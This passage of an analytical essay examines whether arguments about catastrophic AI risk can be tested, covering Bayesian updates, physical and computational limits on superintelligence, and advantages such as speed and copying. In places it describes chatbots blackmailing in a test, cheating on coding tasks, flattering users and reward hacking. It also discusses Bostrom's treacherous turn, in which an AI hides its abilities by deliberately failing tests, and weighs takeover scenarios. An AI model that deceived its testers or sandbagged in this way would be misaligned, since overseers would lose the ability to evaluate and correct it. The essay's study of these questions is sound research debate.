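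Like El Louadi, Barnett and colleagues call a claim unfalsifiable and also argue that the evidence refutes it. In their case, the claim is Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that AIs have alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed six kinds of bad behaviour by chatbots, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, and said their theory predicts such things. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, so the list supports the opposite conclusion. They also say that if the theory were true, people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone much more often than they do.

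*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, an almost line-by-line rebuttal by S.K., gives the standard explanation for why no AI plots have been seen. It argues that no known model could yet survive without people or take over from them, so even a model with that goal would gain nothing by trying. Barnett and colleagues had anticipated a similar argument. They note that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and that the colleague's good behaviour so far would fit that plan perfectly, but nobody believes it without specific evidence.

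S.K.'s assumption is a repair in Lakatos's sense, and it can be a progressive one because it makes a prediction. If models behave well only because they are too weak to gain from behaving badly, their behaviour should get worse as they get stronger, particularly when they think nobody is watching. Barnett and colleagues expect the reverse, since they say models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A defender who adopts S.K.'s assumption but also explains away any improvement in stronger models would be making excuses.

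Defenders also claim credit for predicting the failures that AIs do show. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected that researchers knew of these failures before MIRI existed. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a 1998 paper, describes a program that earned points for riding towards a goal and lost none for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. This is an early case of what people now call reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Defenders may have been right to predict that more capable systems would do the same, but this was hardly the kind of novel, unexpected fact that Lakatos asked for.

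### What one observation is worth

The argument over the missing plots is easier to settle with probabilities. Suppose Anna gives a 10% chance to the theory that AIs will be able to overpower everyone by 2040. She considers a possible observation: by the end of next year, an AI completes a month-long engineering project without help. She thinks this has a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true. It has a probability of 0.6 if the theory is false, because AIs could improve a great deal without ever becoming that powerful. (All these figures are invented.) If the AI completes the project, Bayes's rule gives her new probability for the theory:

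(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

If no AI manages it, the figure is:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.01 / 0.37 ≈ 3%

Neither result would prove or refute the theory, but either would be evidence. Success multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by 1.5, while failure divides them by four, so failure is the stronger evidence. Anna would need six independent successes like this one to go past 50%. Most news of AI progress seems to provide about as much evidence as one such success. It supports the claim that AIs will become overwhelmingly powerful, but only weakly, because most people who reject that claim expect progress too.

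A riskier prediction would raise Anna's confidence much more. If the same observation had a probability of only 0.05 when the theory was false, one success would take her from 10% to 67%. The ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.9 to 0.05, is called the Bayes factor. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* uses it to explain why Popper was right to value successful risky predictions, which have large Bayes factors. If a theory and its rival give an observation the same probability, Anna stays at 10% whether or not she sees it, so a theory that agrees with its rival on the probability of every observation can't gain support from any of them.

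Anna's estimates after success and failure, weighted by the chance of each, must also average to the 10% she started with. She gives success a 63% chance, and her estimate would rise to 14% if it happened and fall to 3% if it didn't. So anyone who becomes more confident of a takeover when AI advances must be ready to become less confident when it stalls. A defender cannot say that recent progress strengthened the case and also that no observation before a takeover could have weakened it.

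The same rule applies to the chatbots. If misbehaviour is evidence for alien drives, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, then good behaviour is evidence against such drives. It may be very weak evidence, for the reason S.K. gives. But the more a defender discounts it by saying that a hostile model would behave well for now, the harder it is for them to explain why we should expect misbehaviour. They would need to say which kinds of misbehaviour a weak but hostile model would fail to suppress.

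### Is the problem the same for both sides?

Some defenders reply that falsifiability is symmetric. If two theories predict the same events for the next few years, no event in those years can favour either, so the sceptic's theory is just as untestable as the alarming one. They compare this to a dog in a burning room. The warning that the fire will grow and kill the dog can be tested early against the claim that the fire will go out, but only at the end against the claim that it will grow and somehow spare the dog. Defenders are frustrated that sceptics who once doubted that advanced AI was coming now accept that it is, and call the remaining disagreement unfalsifiable.

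Critics answer that the relation is asymmetric. "The sky is green" and "the sky is not green" can both be refuted, but "the sky may or may not be green" cannot be, whatever colour the sky is.

Critics and defenders are both right, because they mean different things by "unfalsifiable". Suppose one forecaster predicts between 0 and 100 serious AI accidents next year and another predicts between 0 and 9, each treating every number in their range as equally likely. Forty accidents would refute the second forecast but not the first, so the vaguer forecast is harder to refute, as critics say. Eight accidents would be consistent with both, but the second forecast gave that number a one in ten chance and the first gave it about one in a hundred, so the result would favour the second by a factor of about ten. Vague forecasts therefore gain less support when they are right, and, as defenders say, any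 evidence that favours one forecast over the other counts equally against the other.

This should make both sides more modest. A critic who also expects rapid progress cannot count a year without a takeover as much of a victory. Defenders were right that AI would become powerful, but so were people who drew the opposite conclusion from it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looks forward to humans merging with machines, published a long list of forecasts for 2009 ten years in advance. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess them, and 42% of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true", which the researchers found impressive for such specific claims. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108, which is a good reason to have forecasts assessed independently.

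### Who has to prove what?

Many critics, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, think they can skip this accounting because the burden of proof lies wholly on the other side. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks Andreessen's argument into premises. One is that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, not science. Another is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, with the unstated premise that AI destroying humanity is such a claim. He concludes that the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence is unfounded speculation.

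That conclusion doesn't follow from untestability alone. If nobody can test a claim, nobody can test its denial either, so the lack of a test neither shows which one is true nor justifies assuming either by default. Suppose one hypothesis is that people could build a superintelligence by 2100 if they kept trying, and the other is that they could not. Someone who dislikes the first may treat it like the black swan and assume it is false until engineers produce the machine. But someone who dislikes the second can argue in the same way that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some definite obstacle, and that everyone should assume there is none until a sceptic identifies it.

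Sceptics sometimes compare the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists worked out in detail why the danger from the collider was negligible. Nobody has done the same for superintelligence, so the comparison mainly shows what a good reassurance would look like.

Still, the burden of proof grows with how much a person asserts and how confidently. Carlsmith's estimate of a little over 10% needs much less support than Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that everyone will die, and a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million also needs a great deal. Critics can reasonably say that anyone who understands intelligence well enough to be nearly certain about the end of the world should be able to use that understanding to predict something sooner. This demand doesn't apply to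 a person who says only that nobody knows.

### Are endpoints easier to predict than paths?

Confident defenders answer this demand by saying that people can often predict where a process will end without predicting how it gets there. Scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months from now. No one can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Defenders also often say that a beginner can know a chess engine will win without foreseeing its moves.

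These examples show that the pattern is real, but not that superintelligence fits it. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched enormous numbers of similar atoms decay. Climate scientists forecast long-run averages, which vary less than daily weather, and they have tested their models against past records. Nobody has watched a superintelligence arrive, so confidence about one has to come from the theory that critics want to test.

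The examples also support the critics, because people who predict distant events can usually make predictions that are testable sooner. A scientist who forecasts the climate of 2100 will nearly always forecast 2040 and 2070 too, and would look suspicious if they refused. An astronomer who says an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where telescopes should find it next month. They probably can't say what colour it is, but critics can fairly ask only for predictions about what a theory covers. Someone who claims that greater intelligence brings overwhelming power doesn't need to know which company will lead in 2028 or what kind of program it will use. But they should be able to say whether more capable AIs will win more contests against human opponents with the same resources, and by roughly how much.

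A defender might reply that the danger has no early signs because greater capability brings little additional power until it crosses a threshold. This is possible, but it is an additional assumption. A theory that depends on it deserves less confidence than one that doesn't, unless its proponents have some reason to expect a threshold and some idea of where it lies.

### The machine that fails on purpose

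Even if researchers agree on what weaker AIs ought to show, an AI might deceive the people who test it. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an unfriendly AI behaves well until it is too strong for anyone to stop. It might also hide its abilities and, in his words, "deliberately flunk some of the harder tests".

In his 2015 article *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, John Danaher compares this idea with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that the world contains pointless suffering, such as a deer dying alone in a forest fire, which a good and all-powerful God would not allow. Sceptical theists reply that we can't infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems pointless, since it may serve some good that only God understands. Danaher says Bostrom likewise argues that we can't infer that an AI is safe from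 the fact that it seems safe. In both cases, a believer protects an important belief by appealing to a mind far greater than ours.

Danaher writes that he wants to improve the argument for AI risk, and he notes differences between the cases, including that God is supposed to be maximally powerful and a superintelligence is not. But he thinks this reasoning causes problems in both. A sceptical theist who finds a dying child may have no way to tell whether saving it would frustrate some greater good. Someone who takes the treacherous turn seriously seems forced to wonder whether a dangerous AI already exists and is hiding its intelligence. In 2015, Danaher suggested Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz, as candidates.

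He draws two opposite conclusions and does not choose between them. The idea may be absurd, because it is David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, applied only to computers, in which case people should go back to careful testing. Or it may be correct, in which case Bostrom is not worried enough and everyone should stop AI research at once.

Unlike Hume's doubt about induction, Bostrom's argument gives a particular reason to think that an AI will behave differently after a test, since an AI that wants to be released gains something by passing. People already reason this way about each other. An auditor can investigate a bank without relying on how its staff behave while the auditor is in the room. The auditor can arrive unannounced, compare records that the staff could not have altered, and question junior employees who are bad at lying.

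Similar methods apply to AIs, because deception takes skill. An AI has to recognize that it is being tested, work out which result would serve it, and produce that result convincingly. Systems that can do only some of this should leave traces, such as scores that drop when a high score would have unwelcome consequences. Bostrom himself allowed for a brief moment after an AI first thinks of deceiving people and before it hides that thought. The treacherous turn therefore predicts behavior in AIs of middling ability that researchers can look for. Danaher's worry applies fully only to an AI so good at deception that it leaves no trace.

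### Which claims can anyone test now?

When an argument seems to predict nothing, Armstrong and colleagues look for the most reasonable falsifiable claim in it, even if its author would disown that claim. They apply this method to a well-known paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever goal its makers gave it. They separate a weak claim, that an AI could develop such drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. They think the weak claim is nearly certain, but that the strong one depends on hidden assumptions, such as that AIs will differ from the many humans who show little desire for power.

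The same division applies to claims about power. Writers often defend the weaker claim that an AI could take over the world, then draw conclusions that require the stronger claim that it probably would.

Kovarik and colleagues formulate the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. This claim is even harder to refute, because it concerns only the limit of ever more powerful optimisation. If an AI pursued a goal hard and everyone survived, it might not have pursued it hard enough. They call this the weak version because it does not specify how much optimisation is enough to cause extinction. They avoid the charge of covertly assuming omnipotence by openly defining their agents as arbitrarily powerful and taking no position on whether such agents are realistic or whether the claim is true.

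They then ask whether theory could test the claim, since experiments cannot. A useful model would need, among other things, an environment in which an AI can take almost anything apart, an outcome that represents human extinction, and some way for the AI to get around restrictions, such as copying itself or working through other agents. It should also be simple enough for experts to prove which strategies are best, but each of the other requirements makes the model more complicated and the proofs harder. They conclude that the danger, if it exists, might be "invisible to current scientific methods". They meant this as a reason for concern about the methods, but a critic could fairly quote it as an admission that the claim may not be testable.

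The main versions of the claim therefore differ a great deal in how far anyone can test them:

| Claim | What could count against it | Testable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Some takeover strategy would work | Only a proof from well-tested laws that none can | No |
| Any goal pursued to the extreme ends in extinction | No result from an AI of limited power | No |
| If anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies | Survival past a deadline agreed beforehand | Not until someone builds one |
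| AIs will go from harmless to unstoppable with little in between | A long period in which AIs resist control and people correct them | Gradually, as AIs improve |
| More capable AIs win more contests against people with equal resources | Flat results as models improve | Yes, where the contest is safe to stage |
| AIs hide abilities when that serves their goals | Equal scores whether or not success has a cost to the AI | Partly, with AIs that deceive imperfectly |

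The claims in the last two rows are much narrower than the ones people argue about. Whether an AI beats skilled humans in a staged hacking contest doesn't establish whether a later one could defeat an army. To infer one from the other, a person needs a view about how quickly any advantage grows and whether it carries over to other kinds of contest. Two people could agree about every result so far and still disagree about that. But they could each write down what they expect from the next few models, and whoever predicts less accurately would have a reason to trust their own view of superintelligence less.

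## What could no intelligence do, however great?

No intelligence, however great, could send a message faster than light, or force a win at noughts and crosses against a child who has memorised the right replies. Either limit rules out literal omnipotence, but not every limit makes AI less dangerous.

Some of these limits are also much better established than others. Mathematicians have proved a few. Others follow from well-tested physics and would be wrong only if the physics were. Many of the limits computer scientists rely on are conjectures, which experts believe largely because everyone who looked for a way around them failed. One of the best-known conjectures turned out to be false in October 2026.

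### The physical limits of computing

Every computer is a physical object, so physics limits what it can do. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A year later Hans-Joachim Bremermann estimated the maximum rate at which matter can process information. He divided its energy, mc², by Planck's constant, h, and got roughly 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein derived the maximum information that an object of a given size and energy can hold.

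The table compares these limits with a brain and with the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 for training AI.

| Quantity | Physical limit | Human brain (rough) | H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, in joules | At least 3 × 10⁻²¹ per bit erased (Landauer) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per operation | 7 × 10⁻¹³ per operation |
| Speed, per second and kilogram | At most 10⁵⁰ bits (Bremermann) | 10¹⁵ operations | 10¹⁵ operations |
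| Storage, in bits | At most 3 × 10⁴² for an object of a brain's size and mass (Bekenstein) | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹¹ |

The figures for the brain are guesses. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, but he thought the true number could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. An error of that size hardly matters, since Bremermann's limit is 35 orders of magnitude higher. A machine near that limit would have to use all its mass as energy for computing, and would be more like an exploding hydrogen bomb than an ordinary computer.

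Landauer's limit is the closest of the three. For each operation, an H100 uses over 200 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. This exaggerates the gap, because a multiplication on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip still uses more than 200,000 times the minimum. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less, although nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

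These limits rule out brute force on a large enough problem. The board game Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A computer as heavy as the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for the age of the Earth, would complete about 10⁹² steps, so no machine will ever examine every position. Yet in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo could win without an exhaustive search because it only had to play better than Lee, and it did so by examining a tiny, well-chosen fraction of the possibilities.

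Exhaustive search also fails against encryption, where its failure is more useful. A common type of secret key is 256 bits long, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. At Landauer's minimum and at room temperature, just counting through them would take the entire output of the Sun for about 3 × 10²² years, or about two trillion times the age of the universe. People can rely on this limit today and could rely on it against a superintelligence. But spies and criminals usually look for a flaw in the method, steal the key or fool the person who holds it, and Landauer's limit doesn't prevent any of that.

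### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In 2023, in work with Aysja Johnson, the AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger argued that no intelligence could foresee its opponents' every countermove years ahead. People who fear superintelligence sometimes seem to imagine an AI that could. Such an AI would resemble the intellect that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and for which, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain.

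Heninger assumes a superintelligence with every advantage that physics permits, including any amount of memory and computing power, so any task that is impossible for it is also impossible for a weaker AI. He gives two reasons why even this AI may have little room to outperform humans at a task. People may already do the task almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or it may be so hard that no intelligence could ever do it well. He thinks chaos makes many predictions this hard.

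A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures today's weather with a small error, δ (delta). After a time t, the error in the forecast has grown to about

δ × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda), the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow in that system. Let Δ (capital delta) be the error at which the forecast becomes useless. The forecast lasts until the growing error reaches Δ, at a time T for which

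δ × e^(λT) = Δ

Dividing both sides by δ and taking natural logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, the length of a forecast grows much more slowly than the precision of its measurements. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so that λ = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If the first measurement is 32 times more precise than the forecast needs to be, the error can double five times before the forecast fails, which takes ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add about 20 days, because a factor of a thousand is almost exactly ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days.

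Real weather is even less predictable than this suggests. Errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms, then spread to larger scales, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. According to Heninger, after about ten days present forecasts are no better than historical averages for the place and season. A superintelligence could presumably forecast further ahead than that, but not by years.

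A superintelligence also could not avoid this limit by measuring perfectly, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing both a particle's position and its velocity with complete precision. Heninger's favourite example is pinball. If each bounce made the error in a ball's path ten times larger (an invented figure), an error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would grow to a centimetre in eight bounces. After that, no player, however intelligent, could predict which side of a pin the ball would pass.

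Heninger grants that a chaotic system often has averages that people can predict, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in it that humans have missed. But in some systems the averages also drift chaotically, or depend on how the system started, and then they can't be predicted either.

Heninger also applies the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically under some conditions. If the whole brain magnifies tiny disturbances in the same way, then some of what a person will do is unpredictable in principle, and an AI would find it harder to control that person precisely over a long time. Heninger presents this as plausible and partly unsolved. This unpredictability would not stop an AI from persuading people by ordinary means, since confidence tricksters persuade people without predicting their exact thoughts.

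### Choosing plans that need no forecast

The standard reply to Heninger is that a planner can avoid depending on what it can't predict. A good pinball player keeps the ball near the flippers, where it is under control, and away from the parts of the table where its path is unpredictable, instead of calculating its path for the next minute. A farmer who can't tell whether it will rain next month can dig a reservoir. A competent plan from a superintelligence would likewise work in most of the conditions that might arise.

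The sensitivity that ruins forecasts can even help someone who can keep adjusting the system, because small pushes in the right places can have large effects. In the 1980s NASA used small burns and repeated passes of the Moon to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet on very little fuel. These maneuvers exploited the delicate balance of gravity between the Earth, the Moon and the Sun.

This reply is convincing, but steering a chaotic system takes repeated measurement and access, and a controller who loses contact with the system soon loses control of it. Human opponents, unlike the Moon, would also notice some of the pushes and correct for them. They could deliberately make themselves harder to predict, for example by rolling dice to decide when to inspect a data centre.

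Chaos is a strong objection to takeover scenarios that depend on long-range prediction, such as one in which an AI sets off a chain of events in January and must know how a particular minister will react in June. It is hardly any objection to a scenario in which the AI watches the minister every day and adjusts its approach. Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of AI workers is mostly of this second kind, because the workers respond to events as a company or an army would.

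Some readers objected more simply that Heninger had confused the claim that superintelligence would not know everything, which hardly anybody disputes, with the claim that it would not be far more capable than humans. A computer system that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever and diligent people, each thinking at a hundred times normal speed, could not predict whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but it would still be far more capable than humanity.

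### Problems that are hard to compute

Other limits would apply even to a reasoner with perfect information. The most secure is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to almost any question about what a program will output. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that people usually knew how a well-designed program worked despite the theorem, because it rules out a method for all programs but allows success with particular ones. The theorem limits both sides in a conflict with an AI, since a superintelligence could not have a perfect method for analysing all software, and people can't have a perfect test for which AI programs are safe.

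Most problems of practical interest have a method that works, but it may take too long. Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose the head of Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed list of 300 names almost at once. Finding such a list is much harder, because there are far too many groups of 300 to try and nobody knows a method that is much faster than trying them.

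NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Whether P and NP are the same class is the most famous open question in computer science. A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of problems, including the search for groups of friends, would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

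Nobody had settled the question by early December 2026. Fortnow believes that P and NP are different, which would mean that no intelligence could find a fast general method for these problems. He also expects never to see a proof "by man or machine", and compares setting language models to work on it with asking a crowd of cavemen to reach the Moon. A reader called Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research within months, and that people centuries ago might have thought it equally hopeless to prove which way of stacking spheres is densest, which mathematicians eventually did. They disagree about how hard the proof is to find, but the limit, if there is one, holds whether or not anyone proves it.

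### The limit that fell in October 2026

Many researchers had relied on a bolder conjecture about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition gives values for up to three variables and is met if at least one of them has the value given, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, so the Earth-sized computer described above could not finish the search for a puzzle with only 310 variables.

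*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a cleverer method from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, which is far fewer but still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that, for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If they were right, better methods could reduce the exponent, but not below cn.

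The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic published its own a day later. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's method on 16 October with no human input. Both companies had their results checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line, and other researchers soon posted simpler versions.

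Fortnow's account, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the exponent is n multiplied by

log log n / √(log n)

This fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c, which is what the hypothesis ruled out. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant in front, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still about 0.32 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

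OpenAI's method therefore has no practical effect so far. Stefan Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note from the Vienna University of Technology, calculates that the version with the best running time starts to differ from trying every possibility only at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large. On any input people will ever use, the method just tries every possibility, so it breaks no code that people use.

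It is also narrower in theory than the headlines may have suggested. Fortnow points out that it does not give faster methods for every problem in NP. The best known methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps in the worst case, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers had also proved that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. Those proofs no longer give evidence that the problems are hard, but the problems may still be hard.

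Conjectured limits now deserve less trust than they once did. On 1 November 2026, after AI had refuted this hypothesis and two similar ones within a month, Gasarch published *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a post he had drafted two years earlier on why he believed all three. He believed them because many people had looked for faster methods without success and because he found the conjectures plausible. A fourth conjecture he favoured, that even approximate solutions to certain problems are hard to find, had turned out to be true.

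Another disproved conjecture concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and most experts thought that nobody could lower the exponent. Anthropic lowered it to 1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the work, even with no extra overhead. Gasarch suggested a more cautious conjecture, that nobody can get below 1.5, and joked that an AI would eventually disprove it by a tiny margin.

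Human experts' failure to get past a barrier may reflect their own limits as well as the barrier's difficulty, so a critic should give it less weight than usual when arguing that a much better reasoner couldn't get past it either. Turing's theorem doesn't have this weakness, because its proof covers every possible program, including ones that no human would think of.

### Hard problems with easy cases

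Even a proof that P ≠ NP would restrict an AI less than people might expect, because it would concern the worst cases of a problem, and most of the cases people care about are easier. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle puzzles with many thousands of variables that arise in checking chip designs, although they may fail on the hardest puzzles with a few hundred. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could "work just fine" on the problems we face. It is also possible that P = NP but the method is too slow for anyone to use.

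In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow thinks AI is already delivering most of what people once hoped to get from P = NP. He asks what anyone could do with P = NP now, apart from breaking codes, that they can't do by other means. He doubts that the October result will ever lead to a method that beats existing SAT solvers.

An AI planning a takeover would face many problems, such as scheduling, routing and allocating resources, that in their general form belong to these hard classes. Armies and delivery companies face the same problems and get by with good solutions rather than perfect ones. The AI would likewise benefit from a slightly better schedule than its enemy's, even if the best possible schedule is out of reach.

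### Where a limit would matter

These limits refute the careless versions of the risk argument, which assume a superintelligence would have unlimited power. They barely weaken the versions that Carlsmith and Karnofsky defend, because a limit stops an AI from outdoing people only if the limit is close to what people can already do.

For some tasks, the limit is close to what humans can already do. A superintelligence would be no better than a careful child at noughts and crosses, and hardly better than today's forecasters at predicting the weather on a given day next year. It would also be no better than anyone else at guessing a 256-bit key. But for the skills on Bostrom's list, such as hacking, strategy and technological research, nobody has shown a limit anywhere near the level of the best humans. A critic who could show one for even a single skill would have a much stronger argument than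 that everything has limits.

A limit that applies equally to both sides may not help the weaker one. If neither of two generals can forecast next month's weather, the better general still tends to win. People gain from a limit when they can make the outcome depend on it, as they do when they encrypt a file or choose inspection dates at random.

The gap between brains and the physical limits of computation doesn't give defenders much support either. Physics permits a computer vastly faster than any brain, but it also permits a bridge from London to New York, which doesn't show that anyone will build one. Defenders still have to explain how AIs would make use of what physics permits and get past practical obstacles such as slow experiments, which would limit them long before Bremermann's limit does.

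## Through which mechanisms could an AI outperform people and organisations?

People who expect AI to become extremely powerful usually argue that software could think faster and better than people, copy itself, work on many things at once, and share what it knows. These are independent reasons to expect great capability, so they partly answer the complaint that the powers attributed to superintelligence are ad hoc. But working systems have only some of these advantages so far, and how much any of them helps with a job depends on how much of the job is thinking.

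### Speed

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that an AI running on hardware that already exists could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They explain the figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book. A transistor can switch on and off about a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons, they say, fire only about a hundred times a second. They allow a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of each firing:

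1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

At that speed, a year of thinking would take 53 minutes.

The estimate shows that the switching speed of hardware doesn't limit machines to human speed. Some neurons fire several hundred times a second, but correcting for this would still leave machines with a speed advantage of well over a thousandfold. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as an illustration of what is physically possible, and they count only the work of passing on a neural signal, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They would be surprised if that computation took many more than a thousand further switches in a row, but they acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure.

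The estimate also leaves out the number of chips needed. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Carlsmith guessed, one mind at 10,000 times human speed would need 10¹⁹. That would take about 10,000 H100 chips, drawing seven megawatts and all working on a single train of thought. Each simulated firing would have to finish within a millionth of a second, and a message between two machines in a data centre usually takes at least that long. Engineers might find a way round this delay, but an estimate that counts transistor switches doesn't show how.

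Present systems are much slower than the estimate. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Many commercial models write 50 to 200 tokens a second, while people speak at about three tokens a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is about 30 times faster than speech. A transistor could switch ten million times while that model writes one token, but Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate allows only about 30,000 switches, so the model is about 300 times slower than the estimate. Today's models may also need more words than a person to work something out.

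### Copies

Training a human expert takes decades, and nobody can copy that expert. A company can copy a trained AI as easily as any other large file, so the number of copies it can run depends mainly on the chips it has.

A rough estimate follows from the way companies train models. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Running the model takes about two. A cluster of chips that trains a model on some amount of text could therefore generate about three times as much text in the same period, whatever the size of the model. Suppose the training uses 30 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta and Alibaba reported for models they released in 2025, and lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The cluster could then generate

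3 × 30 trillion / 7.8 million ≈ 12 million tokens per second

This is enough for about 120,000 copies each writing 100 tokens a second, or nearly four million writing at the pace of human speech. The real numbers would be lower, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected that a training cluster could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million is much larger mainly because he assumed that training would take far more computing power, relative to the amount needed to run the finished model.

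A thousand copies of one model may catch fewer of each other's mistakes than a thousand people with different backgrounds would, because the copies may all make the same ones. There may also be too little useful work for so many copies. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era essay on the blog Second Thoughts, predicts diminishing returns from putting a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein on one project, because they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

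### Parallel work

Adding workers speeds up a job only if the job can be divided into parts. Translating a large program into another programming language is easy to divide, because workers can take separate files and seldom need to consult one another.

Such a translation is also a checkable task, meaning that people or programs can verify the result quickly and with little effort. The new program should do what the old one does in any given case, so an AI can compare the two and correct its errors. A negotiation or a military campaign has no old version to compare with, and its parts are much harder to separate.

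### Shared memory and coordination

Large organisations spend much of their effort keeping their members informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand people form nearly 500,000. Managers and departments reduce the number of conversations, but some information gets lost as it passes through them.

AIs can already avoid some of the work of sharing knowledge. An operator can give a model 500 pages to read and then start a hundred copies from that point, each with the pages already in its working memory. *Intermediate Superintelligence* notes that a team of AIs would never have to wait for its one expert, because it could clone the expert. It also suggests that AIs might share memories directly, or communicate through something richer than words. This is mostly extrapolation, because if a hundred copies of a current model each learn something different, they generally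 have to write it down and read each other's notes, as people do.

The essay also predicts that AIs won't play office politics or cover up problems, but only if people succeed in aligning them, which means giving them the goals their makers intend. Arguments for AI risk rest on the assumption that people have failed at this. An AI willing to deceive its makers might deceive other AIs too, and copies of one model can work against each other if they have different instructions. Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs in his scenario cooperate needs its own support.

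### Better thinking

Speed and copying increase the amount of thinking an AI can do, and it might also think better. *Intermediate Superintelligence* argues that differences in skill multiply. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as a strong one's, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many layers of planning, so the effect could be much larger. The essay can't determine whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research.

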